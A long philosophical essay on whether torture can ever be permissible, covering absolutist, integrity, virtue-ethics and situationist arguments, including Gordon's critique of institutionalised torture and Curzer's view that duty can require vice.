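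Absolutists can reply that they would refuse to torture even if they themselves would die as a result. Lovibond, discussing a similar case, calls it "purely accidental" that the threatened harm falls on other people. This reply clears absolutists of cowardice and hypocrisy, but a person may be entitled to give up her own life for a principle without being entitled to give up anyone else's.

Geach's own answer depends on God. He thinks people can see that practices such as lying, infanticide and adultery are generally bad and best not even considered. But people are too biased and know too little about the future to judge when to make an exception. Geach argues that a God who governs people by commands would not leave them without guidance on this, so their knowledge that a practice is generally bad amounts to a divine law forbidding it absolutely. On his view, the law applies to atheists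 too, just as a No Parking sign applies to a driver who thinks a neighbour put it up.

God's control of events then makes it reasonable to obey. God can make sure that nobody has to choose, through no fault of their own, between two forbidden acts, and nobody can secure a good or prevent an evil by defying God. An unbeliever has no such assurance. Geach thought that neither Aristotle nor Foot had given an adequate answer without relying on that assurance.

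### Integrity and self-indulgence

An unbeliever can still reply that Geach's critic has misunderstood why she refuses. Bernard Williams, an English philosopher who was neither a utilitarian nor an absolutist, did most to clarify this. In his best-known example, from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a traveller called Jim comes across a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot the other himself. Williams complains that utilitarians find the answer too obvious because they compare one death with twenty and ignore that Jim would be the killer. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do, and connects this idea with integrity.

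Even so, Williams thought that Jim probably ought to shoot, so his appeal to integrity does not support an absolute prohibition. Torture in the ticking bomb case is harder to justify than the shooting in one respect, because nobody will torture the captive if the interrogator refuses, whereas the man Jim would shoot is going to die anyway. But the captive has planted a bomb, which makes torturing him easier to justify than shooting a man who has done nothing to endanger the others.

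In a later essay, Williams took up the charge that people who refuse in such cases are guilty of moral self-indulgence. He distinguished between caring about other people and caring about oneself as a caring person. A generous man who lends money to a friend thinks about the friend's troubles, while a self-indulgent man thinks about how generous he is. Williams thought the charge applies only to the second kind of concern. He also denied that integrity is a motive, because people with integrity act on their deepest commitments and not in order to have integrity.

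An interrogator may therefore refuse for either sort of reason. She is open to the charge if her main thought is that she could never see herself as a torturer, but not if she is thinking about what she would be doing to the man in front of her. One way to tell which reason moves her is to imagine that a colleague offers to torture him in another room. An interrogator who only wants to avoid being a torturer herself would be relieved, but one who is concerned about the captive would try to stop the colleague.

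Reid's case against torture calls for the second attitude, because it holds that the vice lies in aiming at the captive's agony and that any damage to the torturer's character comes from that aim. So someone who refuses on these grounds is not protecting a self-image, and she can truthfully say that she is considering the captive as well as herself.

But the bomb's victims can ask why she puts the captive's suffering ahead of their lives. Williams's distinction doesn't explain why, so she has to show that her duty not to torture him is stricter than her duty to save them.

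### Kramer on the torturer's power

Two other arguments focus on the person who tortures, though neither comes from virtue ethics. One, Kramer's, begins with the victim. In *Toward a Political Ethics of Torture*, Torrente (2015) says that Kramer combines the familiar ideas that severe pain takes over a person's whole mind and that torture forces its victims into a kind of self-betrayal. Together these ideas explain why most torture is wrong, but Kramer thinks they don't cover every case.

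Kramer then considers "monstrous victims of torture" and compares being tortured with being killed. Both are difficult for an argument based on the victim's suffering. A mass murderer may seem to have little right to complain about pain. And if the police may kill an attacker to stop him, and death is worse than an hour of agony, the harm to him does not explain why they may not torture him. Kramer therefore adds a reason that applies whatever the victim is like. Torrente reports that Kramer borrows it from the American senator John McCain, who said that the reason for not torturing terrorists is about us, not them.

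Kramer argues that an interrogator uses a captive's vulnerability to severe pain to control exactly what the captive does, and will accept only the information from him. In Kramer's view, she acts from "a position of godlike dominion" over the captive, and this sullies her moral integrity. He thinks deliberately inflicting severe pain is sometimes permissible when it briefly disables an attacker. Such pain stops the attacker from doing one thing but leaves him free to do almost anything else.

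Uwe Steinhoff, who has defended torture in some emergencies, criticizes this argument in a hostile review. He argues that police officers who point their guns at a suspect and order him to lie down also use his fear of death to control exactly what he does. He says officers who twist a kidnapper's arm to find his victim are not posing as gods, because gods would already know where the victim was. He also imagines a woman who is swallowed alive by a sadist and uses a device to hurt his stomach until he makes himself vomit. Steinhoff argues that nobody would accuse her of playing God.

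The last example shows that using pain to make someone act is not necessarily wrong. But the woman is in the sadist's power, so the example does not address the more plausible part of Kramer's argument, which concerns power over someone helpless. The police example is harder, since a man with several guns pointed at him is nearly helpless. Perhaps the difference is that a frightened man can still think about what to do, while a torturer tries to make thinking impossible.

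Someone who refuses to torture cannot use Kramer's argument to answer Steinhoff's bluntest question, "so what?" If torture would sully the interrogator's integrity, Geach's critic will tell her to accept that and save the victims. Kramer himself believes that torture can be the morally best choice in an extreme emergency, although it remains wrong, so his ban is not an absolute prohibition.

### The Frieds on constraints

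The legal scholar Charles Fried and his son Gregory, a philosopher, defend such a rule in their book *Because It Is Wrong*. In 1978 Charles Fried wrote that insisting on an absolute prohibition seemed fanatical if killing one innocent person could save a whole nation. In *Heaven* he says that he was wrong, and that torture is an even clearer case than killing.

Fried compares the prohibition on torture to the frame of a picture. People weigh benefits and harms inside the frame, but they do not weigh the prohibition itself against them. Fried thinks the usual mistake is to treat torture as just a very serious harm to be weighed against others. If it were only that, people ought to reduce the total amount of torture in the world, even by torturing one member of a gang of torturers to find the others.

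This view requires a sharp distinction between what people do and what they allow to happen. Fried argues that we need the distinction anyway, because without it everyone would have to spend every waking moment preventing evils and have no time for a life of their own. So people must never become torturers, but they do not have an unlimited duty to stop torture.

To explain why he rejects torture absolutely, Fried contrasts it with killing in battle. A soldier kills to stop an enemy who is resisting him, while a torturer needs his enemy alive and uses pain to overwhelm the victim's will, so that he speaks without really choosing to. Fried sees this as an attack on the capacity for choice that makes someone a moral being. The philosopher Moshe Halbertal has objected that a tortured person is still alive afterwards, and that anyone would rather be tortured than killed. Fried can reply that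 torture is wrong because of how the torturer treats the victim, not because of how much the victim loses. But he sometimes exaggerates by writing as if torture destroyed a person's humanity. Some victims never talk, and many survivors go on to make choices like anyone else.

Fried also asks the people torture would save, "what shall we survive as?" He says that if a doctor kills an old man and gives his organs to several young patients, the patients survive as cannibals. He admits that this is "not quite an argument". It is also unfair to the people near the bomb, who may never learn how the police found it.

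Fried takes the charge of squeamishness more seriously. On this view, a leader who will not order torture may be as unfit for the job as a surgeon who cannot stand the sight of blood. Fried answers that surgery only looks ugly, whereas torture is morally ugly. Like Williams, he denies that good people refuse to torture in order to prove something about themselves.

Fried's picture-frame analogy shows that an absolute prohibition makes sense, and that someone who will not torture one person to prevent ten others from being tortured has not miscalculated. It does not show that the prohibition has no limit, since a frame could include an exception for catastrophes, much as Fried's did in 1978. His point about having a life of one's own suggests that people need not always do whatever would prevent the most harm, but this does not settle the matter either. The interrogator who wants to torture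 is asking for permission to do more than usual to save people, not to be excused from a duty, and Fried needs a separate reason for refusing that permission.

### When there is nothing left to hope for

Much of Reid's account of refusal depends on the odds, unlike Fried's argument. In Allhoff's version of the ticking-bomb case, the interrogator has no alternative to look for and no doubt that torture would work. His six conditions do not state that the bomb will explode if nobody defuses it, so she might still hope for a faulty detonator, but a critic can easily add that condition.

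Real interrogators never know this much, which helps Reid if he is defending a ban in practice. But relying on hope is a problem even in less extreme cases, because there is less to hope for as the evidence improves. If the interrogator's refusal depended on hope, she would have to stop refusing once the danger was certain enough, and her absolute prohibition would be a threshold rule.

Lovibond accepts that anyone who treats even one moral requirement as absolute is likely to cause a disaster sooner or later. In a passage that McPherson quotes in *Moral Absolutes and Neo-Aristotelian Ethical Naturalism*, she observes that some people keep the commandments of their morality "even without hope" that things will turn out all right for them. She suggests that they may have become attached to their post, like sentries who no longer think of leaving it.

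McPherson asks why anyone should have this attachment and not a different one. This is a fair question, because an interrogator brought up in a harsher tradition might be equally attached to a code that allows torture. McPherson argues that an absolute prohibition has to rest on what the act violates. Murder is wrong primarily because of what it does to the victim, whose life is sacred or worthy of reverence. He thinks this is true even for believers, because a good God would forbid murder for what it is. The divine command gives them a further motive to obey, but it isn't the basic reason not to murder. McPherson's examples are murder and sexual violence, but the same reasoning could apply to torture.

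In Allhoff's case, the refuser's reason has to be what she would be doing to the captive, whatever happens afterwards. The sacredness of human life is not enough by itself, since the lives of the bomb's victims are sacred too. She also has to believe that deliberately violating one person is worse than failing to save any number of others. Someone who thinks it is much worse, but that enough deaths could outweigh it, will agree with her when ten lives are at stake, and perhaps a thousand, but not a whole city.

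## Torture as an organised practice and its effect on character

In *Mainstreaming Torture* (2014), the American philosopher Rebecca Gordon argues that torture is usually an organised activity that governments carry on for years. She thinks the ticking-bomb case, with one interrogator, one captive and one decision, is the wrong place to start. She thinks philosophers should judge torture by the habits it forms in torturers and in the public that tolerates them.

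In an interview with Richard Marshall, Gordon says she spent six months in the war zones of Nicaragua in 1984, where she met survivors of torture and at least one torturer. A few years later, a trade unionist in a Salvadoran prison told her how his captors had tortured him. She says they did it "as a matter of course", not to get information.

Gordon writes about what she calls institutionalised state torture. In her definition, an agent of a political body intentionally inflicts severe suffering that breaks down the victim's sensory, psychological and social worlds, in order to establish or maintain that body's power. She applies the definition to the American treatment of prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to long solitary confinement in American prisons. Stephen Kershnar, in a critical review of *Mainstreaming Torture*, objects that the definition leaves out private torturers,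 and that an officer might torture a prisoner just before killing him without gaining any power by it. Both points are correct, but they do little to weaken her definition, because she is trying to describe an institution and not every act of torture.

### MacIntyre on practices

Gordon takes her framework from Alasdair MacIntyre, whose book *After Virtue* (1981) helped revive Aristotle's ethics. MacIntyre was struck by how much lists of virtues differ. Homer admired physical strength, while Benjamin Franklin included cleanliness and silence. The New Testament praises humility, which Aristotle seems to have counted as a vice. In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an extract from the book, MacIntyre looks for a single idea behind all the lists, starting with what he calls practices.

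A practice is a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people gain goods that belong to the activity, and over time they extend their abilities and their ideas of what the activity is for. Architecture, farming, chess, physics, painting and bringing up a family are practices, but bricklaying and planting turnips are not.

MacIntyre explains the difference between internal and external goods with the example of a seven-year-old who wants sweets but does not want to learn chess. An adult offers the child fifty cents' worth of sweets for playing and another fifty cents' worth for winning. As long as the child cares only about the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. He may later come to enjoy the analysis, imagination and competition that chess involves, and then he would defeat only himself by cheating.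 These pleasures and the skills of chess are internal goods because people can get them only from chess or a game very like it, while sweets, money and fame are external goods, which people can get in many other ways.

MacIntyre's first definition of a virtue follows from this. A virtue is an acquired quality that helps people achieve the goods internal to practices, and without it they cannot achieve them. He argues that every practice needs justice, courage and honesty, because learners have to give others their due, take risks and listen to the truth about their own failings. He allows that a great violinist may be vicious, but thinks such people depend on the virtues of others to keep the practice going. Practices also need institutions, such as chess clubs and hospitals. Institutions have to pursue money and status, and can corrupt the practice unless enough of the practice's members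 are virtuous.

This definition is incomplete, since someone could be an excellent physician and still live badly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he adds that virtues must also help people seek what is good in their lives as a whole and sustain the traditions that give those lives a context. MacIntyre uses "tradition" to mean a continuing argument about how to live, not a fixed set of beliefs. In his view, the *telos*, or purpose, of human life is to take part in the search for the good life and to try to live it.

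### Gordon's "false practice"

Organised torture looks much like a practice, because torturers work in teams, learn techniques from older colleagues and have views about who does the job well. But if it is a practice, and virtues are the qualities that help people succeed in practices, then an efficient torturer's detachment seems to be a virtue.

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre asks whether a practice could be evil, with torture as one of his examples. He concedes that evil practices might exist but doubts that they do, and says he does not believe torture fits his description of a practice. This is more guarded than the "no" that Gordon reports. MacIntyre also says that people can use a virtue such as justice to criticize a practice, which makes sense because the virtues have to serve a whole life and a community as well as practices.

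MacIntyre does not explain in detail why torture fails to fit his definition of a practice, but his account of internal goods suggests a reason. When one person achieves such a good, everyone in the practice benefits. His example is W. G. Grace, whose new ways of batting enriched cricket for everyone who played it. Torture requires a captive, as chess requires an opponent, but nothing the torturer achieves could be good for the captive.

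Gordon calls torture a "false practice", a term she takes from Christopher Lutz's book on MacIntyre. A false practice meets most of the conditions for a practice but is evil, and the habits it forms hinder people in their search for a good life. In another review of *Mainstreaming Torture*, Pramod Nayar (2016) explains that Gordon still thinks of torture as a practice in a broader sense, because it has internal goods and shapes the people who engage in it.

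According to Gordon, the internal goods of torture are the production of truth, enemies and more torturers. She uses "truth" ironically, meaning that torturers manufacture it. An example is a false confession that, according to George Hunsinger's *Unjustifiable acts* (2015), Colin Powell unwittingly used at the United Nations in 2003 to argue for invading Iraq. Torture produces enemies in a similar way, because a government that tortures a man as a terrorist publicly marks him as one.

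These goods are probably not all internal in MacIntyre's sense. A government can forge documents to get a false story, or use propaganda to create an enemy, without torturing anyone. Only producing torturers clearly requires torture. However, Gordon can drop the word "internal" and keep her main claim. She only needs to show that organised torture trains people in certain habits and that those habits are bad.

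### Courage, justice, temperance and wisdom

Gordon describes the damage to each of the four cardinal virtues. Courage normally means facing fear or pain for something worthwhile, but among torturers it comes to mean overcoming squeamishness about hurting someone else. A recruit's hesitation may be the best thing about him, but to other torturers it looks like weakness.

Gordon argues that torture undermines justice because it puts punishment before trial, and in many cases the authorities never try the suspect at all. Kershnar replies that some philosophers regard torturing a terrorist as defence, or think that he has forfeited his right not to be hurt. If they are correct, the torture may be just. Gordon's point would still apply to a captive whose guilt nobody has established, but it does not answer someone who says that the purpose is to stop an attack, not to punish.

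Temperance is moderation in pleasure, and Gordon says interviews with torturers suggest they have little respect for colleagues who enjoy the work. Torturers therefore seem to value a kind of self-control, which they use to do terrible things more steadily. Following Thomas Aquinas, Gordon also counts humility as part of temperance. Torturers lack humility because they assume they know what is in another person's mind. She points out that some supposed terrorists were unlucky men who had been rounded up in Afghanistan and sold.

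Gordon connects practical wisdom, more than any other virtue, with the wider public. She quotes Hannah Arendt, who thought that people who had done great evil shared a "quite authentic inability to think". Torturers have to avoid thinking about what they are doing, and citizens learn not to think about what officials do for their protection. Gordon calls this culpable ignorance, a failure to admit something that one could find out. She also accuses the public of cowardice, and in a blog post about her book she warns Americans that they "risk becoming a nation of cowards" if they accept any cruelty to others for the sake of their own safety. Hunsinger adds that the book describes the corruption of particular professions, with doctors supervising torture, lawyers looking for loopholes and journalists spreading propaganda.

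Kershnar doubts that the details of interrogation policy much affect most people's virtue. He suggests that torture might change a few people greatly and everyone else very little, and that this is hard to reconcile with the outrage so many people feel about torture.

Opinion polls show what one would expect if tolerating torture made people callous, but they do not settle whether it does. Gordon mentions polls in which Americans supported torture more in 2014 than at the height of the "war on terror", and Hunsinger cites one in which 75 per cent of white non-evangelical Protestants thought the CIA's torture was justified. People may also have approved of torture because they were afraid, or because politicians they trusted defended it. Nayar recommends reading Gordon alongside writers who think that American society already approved of torture and that this helped the government to authorize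 it. If those writers are right, callousness would be partly a cause of the torture and not just an effect.

### Torturers in Greece and Brazil

Studies of torturers themselves provide better evidence. A military junta ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974, and its military police tortured opponents. The psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros examined the testimony that 21 former military policemen gave at their trials in 1975, and later interviewed 16 of them at length. She described the results in *The Official Torturer* (1988) and in a later book.

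The men were conscripts, and she found no record of disturbed or delinquent behaviour before their service, but the army had looked for physically strong recruits from anti-communist families. Their training began with beatings, exhausting exercise and degrading orders. Instructors told the men they belonged to an elite and gave them privileges that other soldiers lacked. The army then introduced them to torture gradually. A recruit might first take food to the prisoners, then stand guard while other men tortured them, then join in a group beating, and finally torture someone himself.

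This fits both Gordon's account of how torture reproduces itself and Aristotle's idea that people acquire a character by acting in certain ways. But by the time of the interviews the men were leading ordinary lives. The change in them might have been temporary, or a man might be able to hold down a job and look after his family while remaining callous about certain people. Haritos-Fatouros's interviews show how the army overcame the men's reluctance, but they are weak evidence of whether the army made them worse in every part of their lives.

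She later worked with the sociologist Martha Huggins and the psychologist Philip Zimbardo on *Violence Workers* (2002), a study of Brazilian police under the military government of 1964 to 1985. Huggins interviewed 23 men, 14 of whom had tortured or killed people. The others had worked in the system that made this possible. The researchers again found little sign that the men had started out as sadists. They emphasized secrecy, membership of closed units, pressure from superiors and ideas about how a man should behave. The work exhausted some of the men.

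The Brazilian interviews support what Gordon says about temperance. Some of the policemen excused the professional, who used violence rationally for a purpose, but condemned the colleague who lost control or hurt people for pleasure. A torturer can therefore keep a good opinion of himself by comparing himself with somebody worse.

Neither study can separate the effects of torturing from the effects of selection and training. The Greek army selected its recruits, brutalized them, taught them to despise communists and then had them torture people. If they became callous, any of these steps might be responsible. A researcher would need to compare them with similar men who had the same training but never tortured anyone, and no one could ethically arrange such an experiment. The Brazilian study included only a few men who had not tortured, and they had different jobs and may already have had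 different temperaments. The samples also leave out men who refused to be interviewed, and everyone in them was recalling, years later, acts he had good reason to excuse.

Gordon objects to organised torture, which includes choosing and training the torturers, so it makes little difference to her argument which part does the damage. This uncertainty matters more to someone who claims that a single act of torture corrupts the person who does it, because the studies provide almost no evidence about people who torture once.

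### Military training and moral injury

In *Torture and the Military Profession* (2007), the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale compares this psychological research on torturers with the way modern armed forces train soldiers. She argues that some military training encourages the same habits of unreflective obedience and emotional detachment, even though officers also claim to value moral judgement. On her view, torture by soldiers of democratic countries is partly a predictable result of their training.

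Wolfendale also uses the point against the ticking-bomb argument. An interrogator would need skill to get the truth quickly from a committed terrorist, so somebody must have trained him beforehand. Anyone who defends torture in that emergency must therefore defend the training too. But training that makes a man willing to torture on command also makes him less likely to ask whether the command is justified. This is a serious problem for a policy of torturing only when necessary, though the objection depends on the assumption that no army could teach the technique without also teaching blind obedience.

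Research on moral injury examines how harming people can affect those who do it. Brett Litz and colleagues (2009) used the term for the lasting distress that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Shira Maguen and colleagues (2010) studied 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq. The 40 per cent who reported killing someone or being responsible for a death had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anger, alcohol abuse and relationship problems than the others, even after the researchers allowed for how much combat they had seen. Victoria Williamson and colleagues (2018) reviewed 13 studies of morally injurious events at work and also found a link with post-traumatic stress and depression, although the events accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in post-traumatic stress.

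Most of this research is about soldiers rather than torturers, and it relies on self-reports. Soldiers who kill may also differ from those who do not in ways the researchers did not measure. A more basic difficulty in using the research to support Gordon is that distress is not evidence of vice. Gordon says that torture teaches people not to think or feel about what they are doing, and a man who had fully learned this would show no moral injury. A man who lies awake because of what he did to a prisoner still has a conscience, which if anything shows that some of his virtue has survived. His distress is good evidence only that harming others can make a person suffer.

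### Situations and character

The Greek and Brazilian studies suggest that fairly ordinary men can become torturers. Some philosophers, known as situationists, conclude that character does little to explain who becomes one. John Doris, the best known of them, argues in *Lack of Character* (2002) that few people have traits such as honesty or compassion that guide them reliably across very different circumstances.

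His evidence includes Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that. In an early version, 26 of the 40 men went all the way to 450 volts. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone instead of in person, only about a fifth did. The volunteers presumably had a similar range of characters in both versions, so the difference seems to come from where the experimenter was.

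Doris and Dominic Murphy apply this idea to war in *From My Lai to Abu Ghraib* (2007), named after the 1968 massacre of Vietnamese villagers by American troops and the American abuse of prisoners in Iraq. They argue that combat, military culture and propaganda can damage soldiers' ability to recognize moral considerations and act on them. They think this often excuses the soldiers from blame, though it does not justify what they did. If they are right, a country that wants to prevent torture should keep interrogators out of situations in which decent people behave badly, rather than rely on the interrogators' virtue. It could, for example, let outsiders inspect its prisons.

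Virtue ethicists reply that the experiments test a cruder idea of character than theirs. Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), points out that for the ancient philosophers character included how a person reasons about a situation, not just a tendency to behave the same way everywhere. Many of Milgram's volunteers sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter. They felt compassion but did not know what to do when it conflicted with their respect for a scientist who seemed responsible. Practical wisdom is supposed to help people deal with such conflicts, and Aristotle never thought that most people had it.

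Some people do resist. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the American troops and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. His courage shows that the situation did not determine everyone's behaviour. But very few men at My Lai acted as he did, and a safeguard that depends on such people will usually fail.

Gordon can accept much of this. MacIntyre himself says that some institutions foster the virtues and others endanger them, so both would expect a bad institution to produce bad conduct. The length of the Greek training is also hard to explain if character hardly matters. The military police could have put any conscript in a cell with a prisoner and an officer giving orders. Instead they spent months hardening conscripts, which suggests that they were trying to change something in the men as well as in their situation.

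Situationism is a stronger objection to the claim that this change is deep. If the men tortured because of the unit they were in and stopped once they left it, they may have acquired a way of behaving in that unit rather than a lasting vice. Gordon's argument requires habits that last and extend to other situations, and the studies provide only weak evidence of such habits.

### A single emergency

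Even if organised torture always corrupts people, it does not follow that nobody should ever torture in an emergency. Gordon says her subject is not Jack Bauer, the hero of the television series *24*, who tortures people to save Los Angeles. When Marshall asks her about such cases, she mostly answers that they do not happen. Torture needs trained people and equipment. A terrorist who knows when the bomb will go off also knows how long he has to hold out, and the police cannot have the certainty that Allhoff stipulates.

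Kershnar replies that a consequentialist does not need certainty. On that view, torture that worked only a quarter of the time might still be justified if the successes prevented a war. This is correct about consequentialism, but the calculation would also have to include the people whom a standing organisation would torture for nothing. Gordon's objections are much stronger against setting up such an organisation, even the professional torture force that William Casebeer discusses, than against a frightened policeman who hurts a prisoner once in his life.

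Her account of habits has the same limit. She quotes Aristotle's remark that we become brave by doing brave acts, but this describes how repeated acts form character. A single act of torture might be the first of many, or it might disturb the torturer so badly that he never does it again. To show that the single act is itself vicious, one has to say what is wrong with it apart from the habit it may start. Kershnar similarly objects that to judge the practice, we still have to ask whether individual acts of torture are unfair or violate the victim's rights.

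Gordon would answer that an institution is more than a collection of separate acts. She is right that a weekly decision to torture one suspect has effects that nobody would notice by examining each decision alone. A court that looked at one case at a time might never see that the interrogators had stopped expecting to find anyone innocent. But these effects add to the wrong that each victim suffers and cannot replace it.

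### Soldiers, surgeons and torturers

Gordon's argument, like Loveless's, faces the difficulty that a just war may harden a soldier without being wrong. Kershnar suggests that if torture meant that fewer soldiers had to shoot people, it is unclear whether a country that used it would be less virtuous overall. He also compares torturers to the crew of the *Enola Gay*, which dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The crew thought they were doing a dirty but necessary job, and he says that even if they were mistaken, this does not make them vicious.

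The same difficulty affects Gordon's description of courage. Medical students have to overcome their squeamishness before they can cut into a body, and nobody thinks this deforms them. Overcoming a natural reluctance is bad only if the reluctance was a response to something that mattered.

A virtue ethicist can point to differences between a soldier's habits and a torturer's. MacIntyre describes courage as the capacity to risk harm to oneself for the sake of people or causes one cares about, and a torturer, unlike a soldier in battle, normally runs no such risk. A well-trained soldier also learns to stop when the enemy surrenders, whereas a torturer harms people who can no longer fight. A hardened soldier can still see a prisoner as somebody he must protect, but a torturer has to unlearn that attitude.

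These differences are real, but they draw on a judgement about what people may do to a prisoner. We call the soldier's restraint a virtue and the torturer's detachment a vice because we already think that a helpless captive has a claim not to be hurt. Hunsinger, a theologian who founded a religious campaign against torture, makes a related objection. He accepts that torture distorts the four virtues but thinks that this "does not get to the heart of why torture is wrong". For him, torture is wrong chiefly because it desecrates the love of God. An unbeliever could make the same objection by appealing to the wrong done to the captive. If a drug could restore torturers' characters every evening, their captives would have just as much to complain about.

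## Virtue ethicists who think torture can be required

Some virtue ethicists reject the premise that nobody should ever act viciously, and think an interrogator ought to torture if nothing else will prevent a disaster. Even Reid, who defends absolute prohibitions in *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions*, says that virtue ethicists need not accept them. They can hold the weaker view that virtuous people usually follow moral rules and find it painful to break one. Reid thinks many of his colleagues would readily accept this view.

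Virtue ethicists also disagree about what makes an act right, and none of their three best-known definitions clearly rules out torture.

### Three definitions of a right act

The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse proposed in 1991 that an act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances. She later changed "would do" to "would characteristically do", because even virtuous people sometimes act out of character.

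To apply this to the ticking-bomb case, we have to know what a virtuous interrogator would do, and people disagree about that. Those who think compassion for the victims would move her to torture will conclude that torture is right, while those who think she could never bring herself to do it will conclude that it is wrong. Asking which act would be kind or cruel does not help much, since torture is cruel to the captive and refusing looks callous towards the people near the bomb.

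Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, raises two further problems for Hursthouse. First, a just and generous person may lack practical wisdom in a field she knows nothing about, such as medicine or law. This is especially awkward for torture because, if Gordon is right, the people with the most experience of it are unlikely to be virtuous. Second, virtuous people can be mistaken through no fault of their own. Swanton imagines wise policy makers who restrict genetically modified food as a precaution, when it would have been safe and fed more people. Similarly, a virtuous interrogator might torture a man on excellent evidence and then discover that he knew nothing. By Hursthouse's definition, she may have acted rightly, but that would be hard to justify to the man.

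According to Swanton, Slote defines an act as right if and only if it expresses an admirable motive, or at least does not express a deplorable one. An interrogator who tortures purely out of concern for the victims seems to act rightly, while one who does the same out of hatred acts wrongly. But an interrogator who refuses out of concern for the captive also has a good motive, so the definition may permit torture without requiring it. The definition also leaves open whether anyone can have a good motive while aiming at another person's agony. Reid would deny that this is possible.

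Swanton objects that well-meaning people can do foolish things. Slote answers that people who really want to help will try to find out the facts, so a well-motivated interrogator would want to know whether she had the right man. Swanton replies that people can be ignorant without being arrogant or careless. She also draws on Ross's example of a man who pays a debt only because he fears the legal consequences. Ross thought that paying was right, although the man's motive gave it no moral worth. Similarly, an interrogator's motives may affect what we think of her more than they affect what she ought to do.

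Swanton's own definition of right action starts from the idea that each virtue has a target. A large gift to people in great need can hit the target of generosity even if the donor gives it grudgingly. For Swanton, an act is right if it is virtuous overall, and she prefers to reserve "right" for the best act available, or one of the best. She rejects the more permissive view that any act that is not vicious overall is right.

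Torture that leads the police to the bomb hits one target of benevolence, because it saves lives. But Swanton thinks promoting good results is only one way virtuous people respond to the world. They also respect people, and they honour values such as justice by not acting unjustly themselves, even to promote justice. An interrogator who tortures does badly by these standards. Swanton accepts that the same act can be virtuous in one respect and vicious in another, and she has no formula for deciding whether it is virtuous overall.

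Swanton thinks a virtue can sometimes count against an act. In her example, Tim leaves a conference discussion he is enjoying to keep a lonely stranger company. This is kind, but the stranger could have made more effort, and Tim keeps sacrificing himself like this even though he has resolved to stop. Swanton thinks his kindness makes the act worse. An absolutist could similarly argue that compassion does not count in favour of an act when it is expressed through torture. A defender of torture could reply that cruelty counts for less when the victim is holding a city to ransom. Swanton allows that there may be a few universal moral principles, but she does not discuss whether a ban on torture is one of them.

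She also thinks the meaning of "cruel" varies with context. Conservationists in New Zealand poison opossums with cyanide to protect the forests. One person calls this cruel because of what it does to the animals, while another, who knows how much it distresses the poisoner, denies it. People could disagree about a reluctant interrogator in the same way.

Finally, Swanton accepts that luck can affect whether an act is right. If two interrogators torture on equally good evidence and only one of the captives knows anything, only that captive's interrogator can hit the target. The other may be blameless, but she has not done the right thing. Swanton does not intend her definition as a method for making decisions, and an interrogator who has to decide before she knows the result could not use it as one.

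### Tragic dilemmas and moral remainder

Hursthouse makes an exception to her definition for what she calls tragic dilemmas, from which a virtuous person "cannot emerge with her life unmarred". In a passage that Curzer (2015) quotes in *Against Idealization in Virtue Ethics*, she says that the right decision in such a dilemma is the one a virtuous person would make, but that what this person decides to do may be "too terrible to be called 'right' or 'good'". An interrogator might therefore be right to decide to torture, even though she could not be said to have acted well.

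A well-known example of such a dilemma comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a Nazi doctor makes Sophie choose which of her two children will die and will kill both if she refuses. Swanton thinks that Sophie may have acted rightly overall, because the way she made the choice is part of what she did. Hursthouse's distinction lets us call the decision right without calling anything about the act good.

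Hursthouse adds that a virtuous person would do the terrible thing with great pain and regret, whereas a vicious person would do it gladly or indifferently. If that is enough to stop the act from being vicious, torturing a captive is not always vicious, and the argument for an absolute ban fails at an early step. Reid would reply that the interrogator's regret does not change her aim.

Philosophers use the term moral remainder for the guilt, regret or debt left over after even the best available choice. According to Reid, Hursthouse thinks that a virtuous person who had to do something normally vicious would feel guilt and shame, think less of herself, and regret having been in that situation. Reid uses this to distinguish moral rules from the rules of musical composition, since a composer who breaks one of those rules to good effect has nothing to feel bad about.

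However, moral remainder does not show which choice was right. An interrogator who refuses to torture will also feel terrible when the bomb goes off, so a decent person who expects to feel guilty either way has to decide on some other basis.

Hursthouse was cautious about absolute prohibitions. She thought some acts "connote depravity", but Reid notes that she discussed absolute prohibitions only in passing, as "the (possible) existence of a few". If torture is one of these acts, no virtuous person would choose it even in a tragic dilemma. Her definition is compatible both with that view and with the view that a virtuous person would torture and regret it for the rest of her life.

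### Curzer's argument that duty can require vice

The American philosopher Howard Curzer is more definite. In "In Search of a Reasonably Clear Conscience", his Los Angeles Review of Books review of a book by Paul Woodruff, he considers Woodruff's claim that in some dilemmas even the least bad choice is still bad. Curzer asks how the morally best choice could be morally wrong. In his own work, he argues that torture can be vicious without being wrong.

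In *Admirable Immorality, Dirty Hands, Ticking Bombs, and Torturing Innocents*, Curzer (2006) argues that torture is morally required when it is the only way to avert a disaster, even if the victim is innocent. He also thinks that torture is vicious, so someone who tortures to save a city has "dirty hands" because she does her duty by acting viciously. Someone who refuses acts virtuously but wrongly, which Curzer calls "admirable immorality". He agrees with Reid that torturers act viciously, but thinks that people should sometimes torture anyway. Allhoff also thinks that torture is sometimes morally required, but he doesn't rely on this distinction between virtue and duty.

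Meisels (2007), in *Torture and the Problem of Dirty Hands*, explains that Curzer contrasts virtue, which people acquire by habit, with duty, which they work out by reasoning. His argument can be set out like this:

1. A virtue is a habitual disposition to act in ways that are usually right.
2. Torture is usually very wrong, so virtuous people have a settled disposition not to torture.
3. People find out what their duty is by reasoning carefully about the particular case.
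4. In a very rare case, careful reasoning shows that they must torture to prevent a disaster.
5. Their habitual disposition does not disappear because of one rare case.
6. So in that case virtue opposes torture and duty requires it, and they ought to do their duty.

An absolutist will reject step 4, and the other steps don't support it. Curzer's account of habit explains why a good person would hate to torture, but not why she ought to do it anyway.

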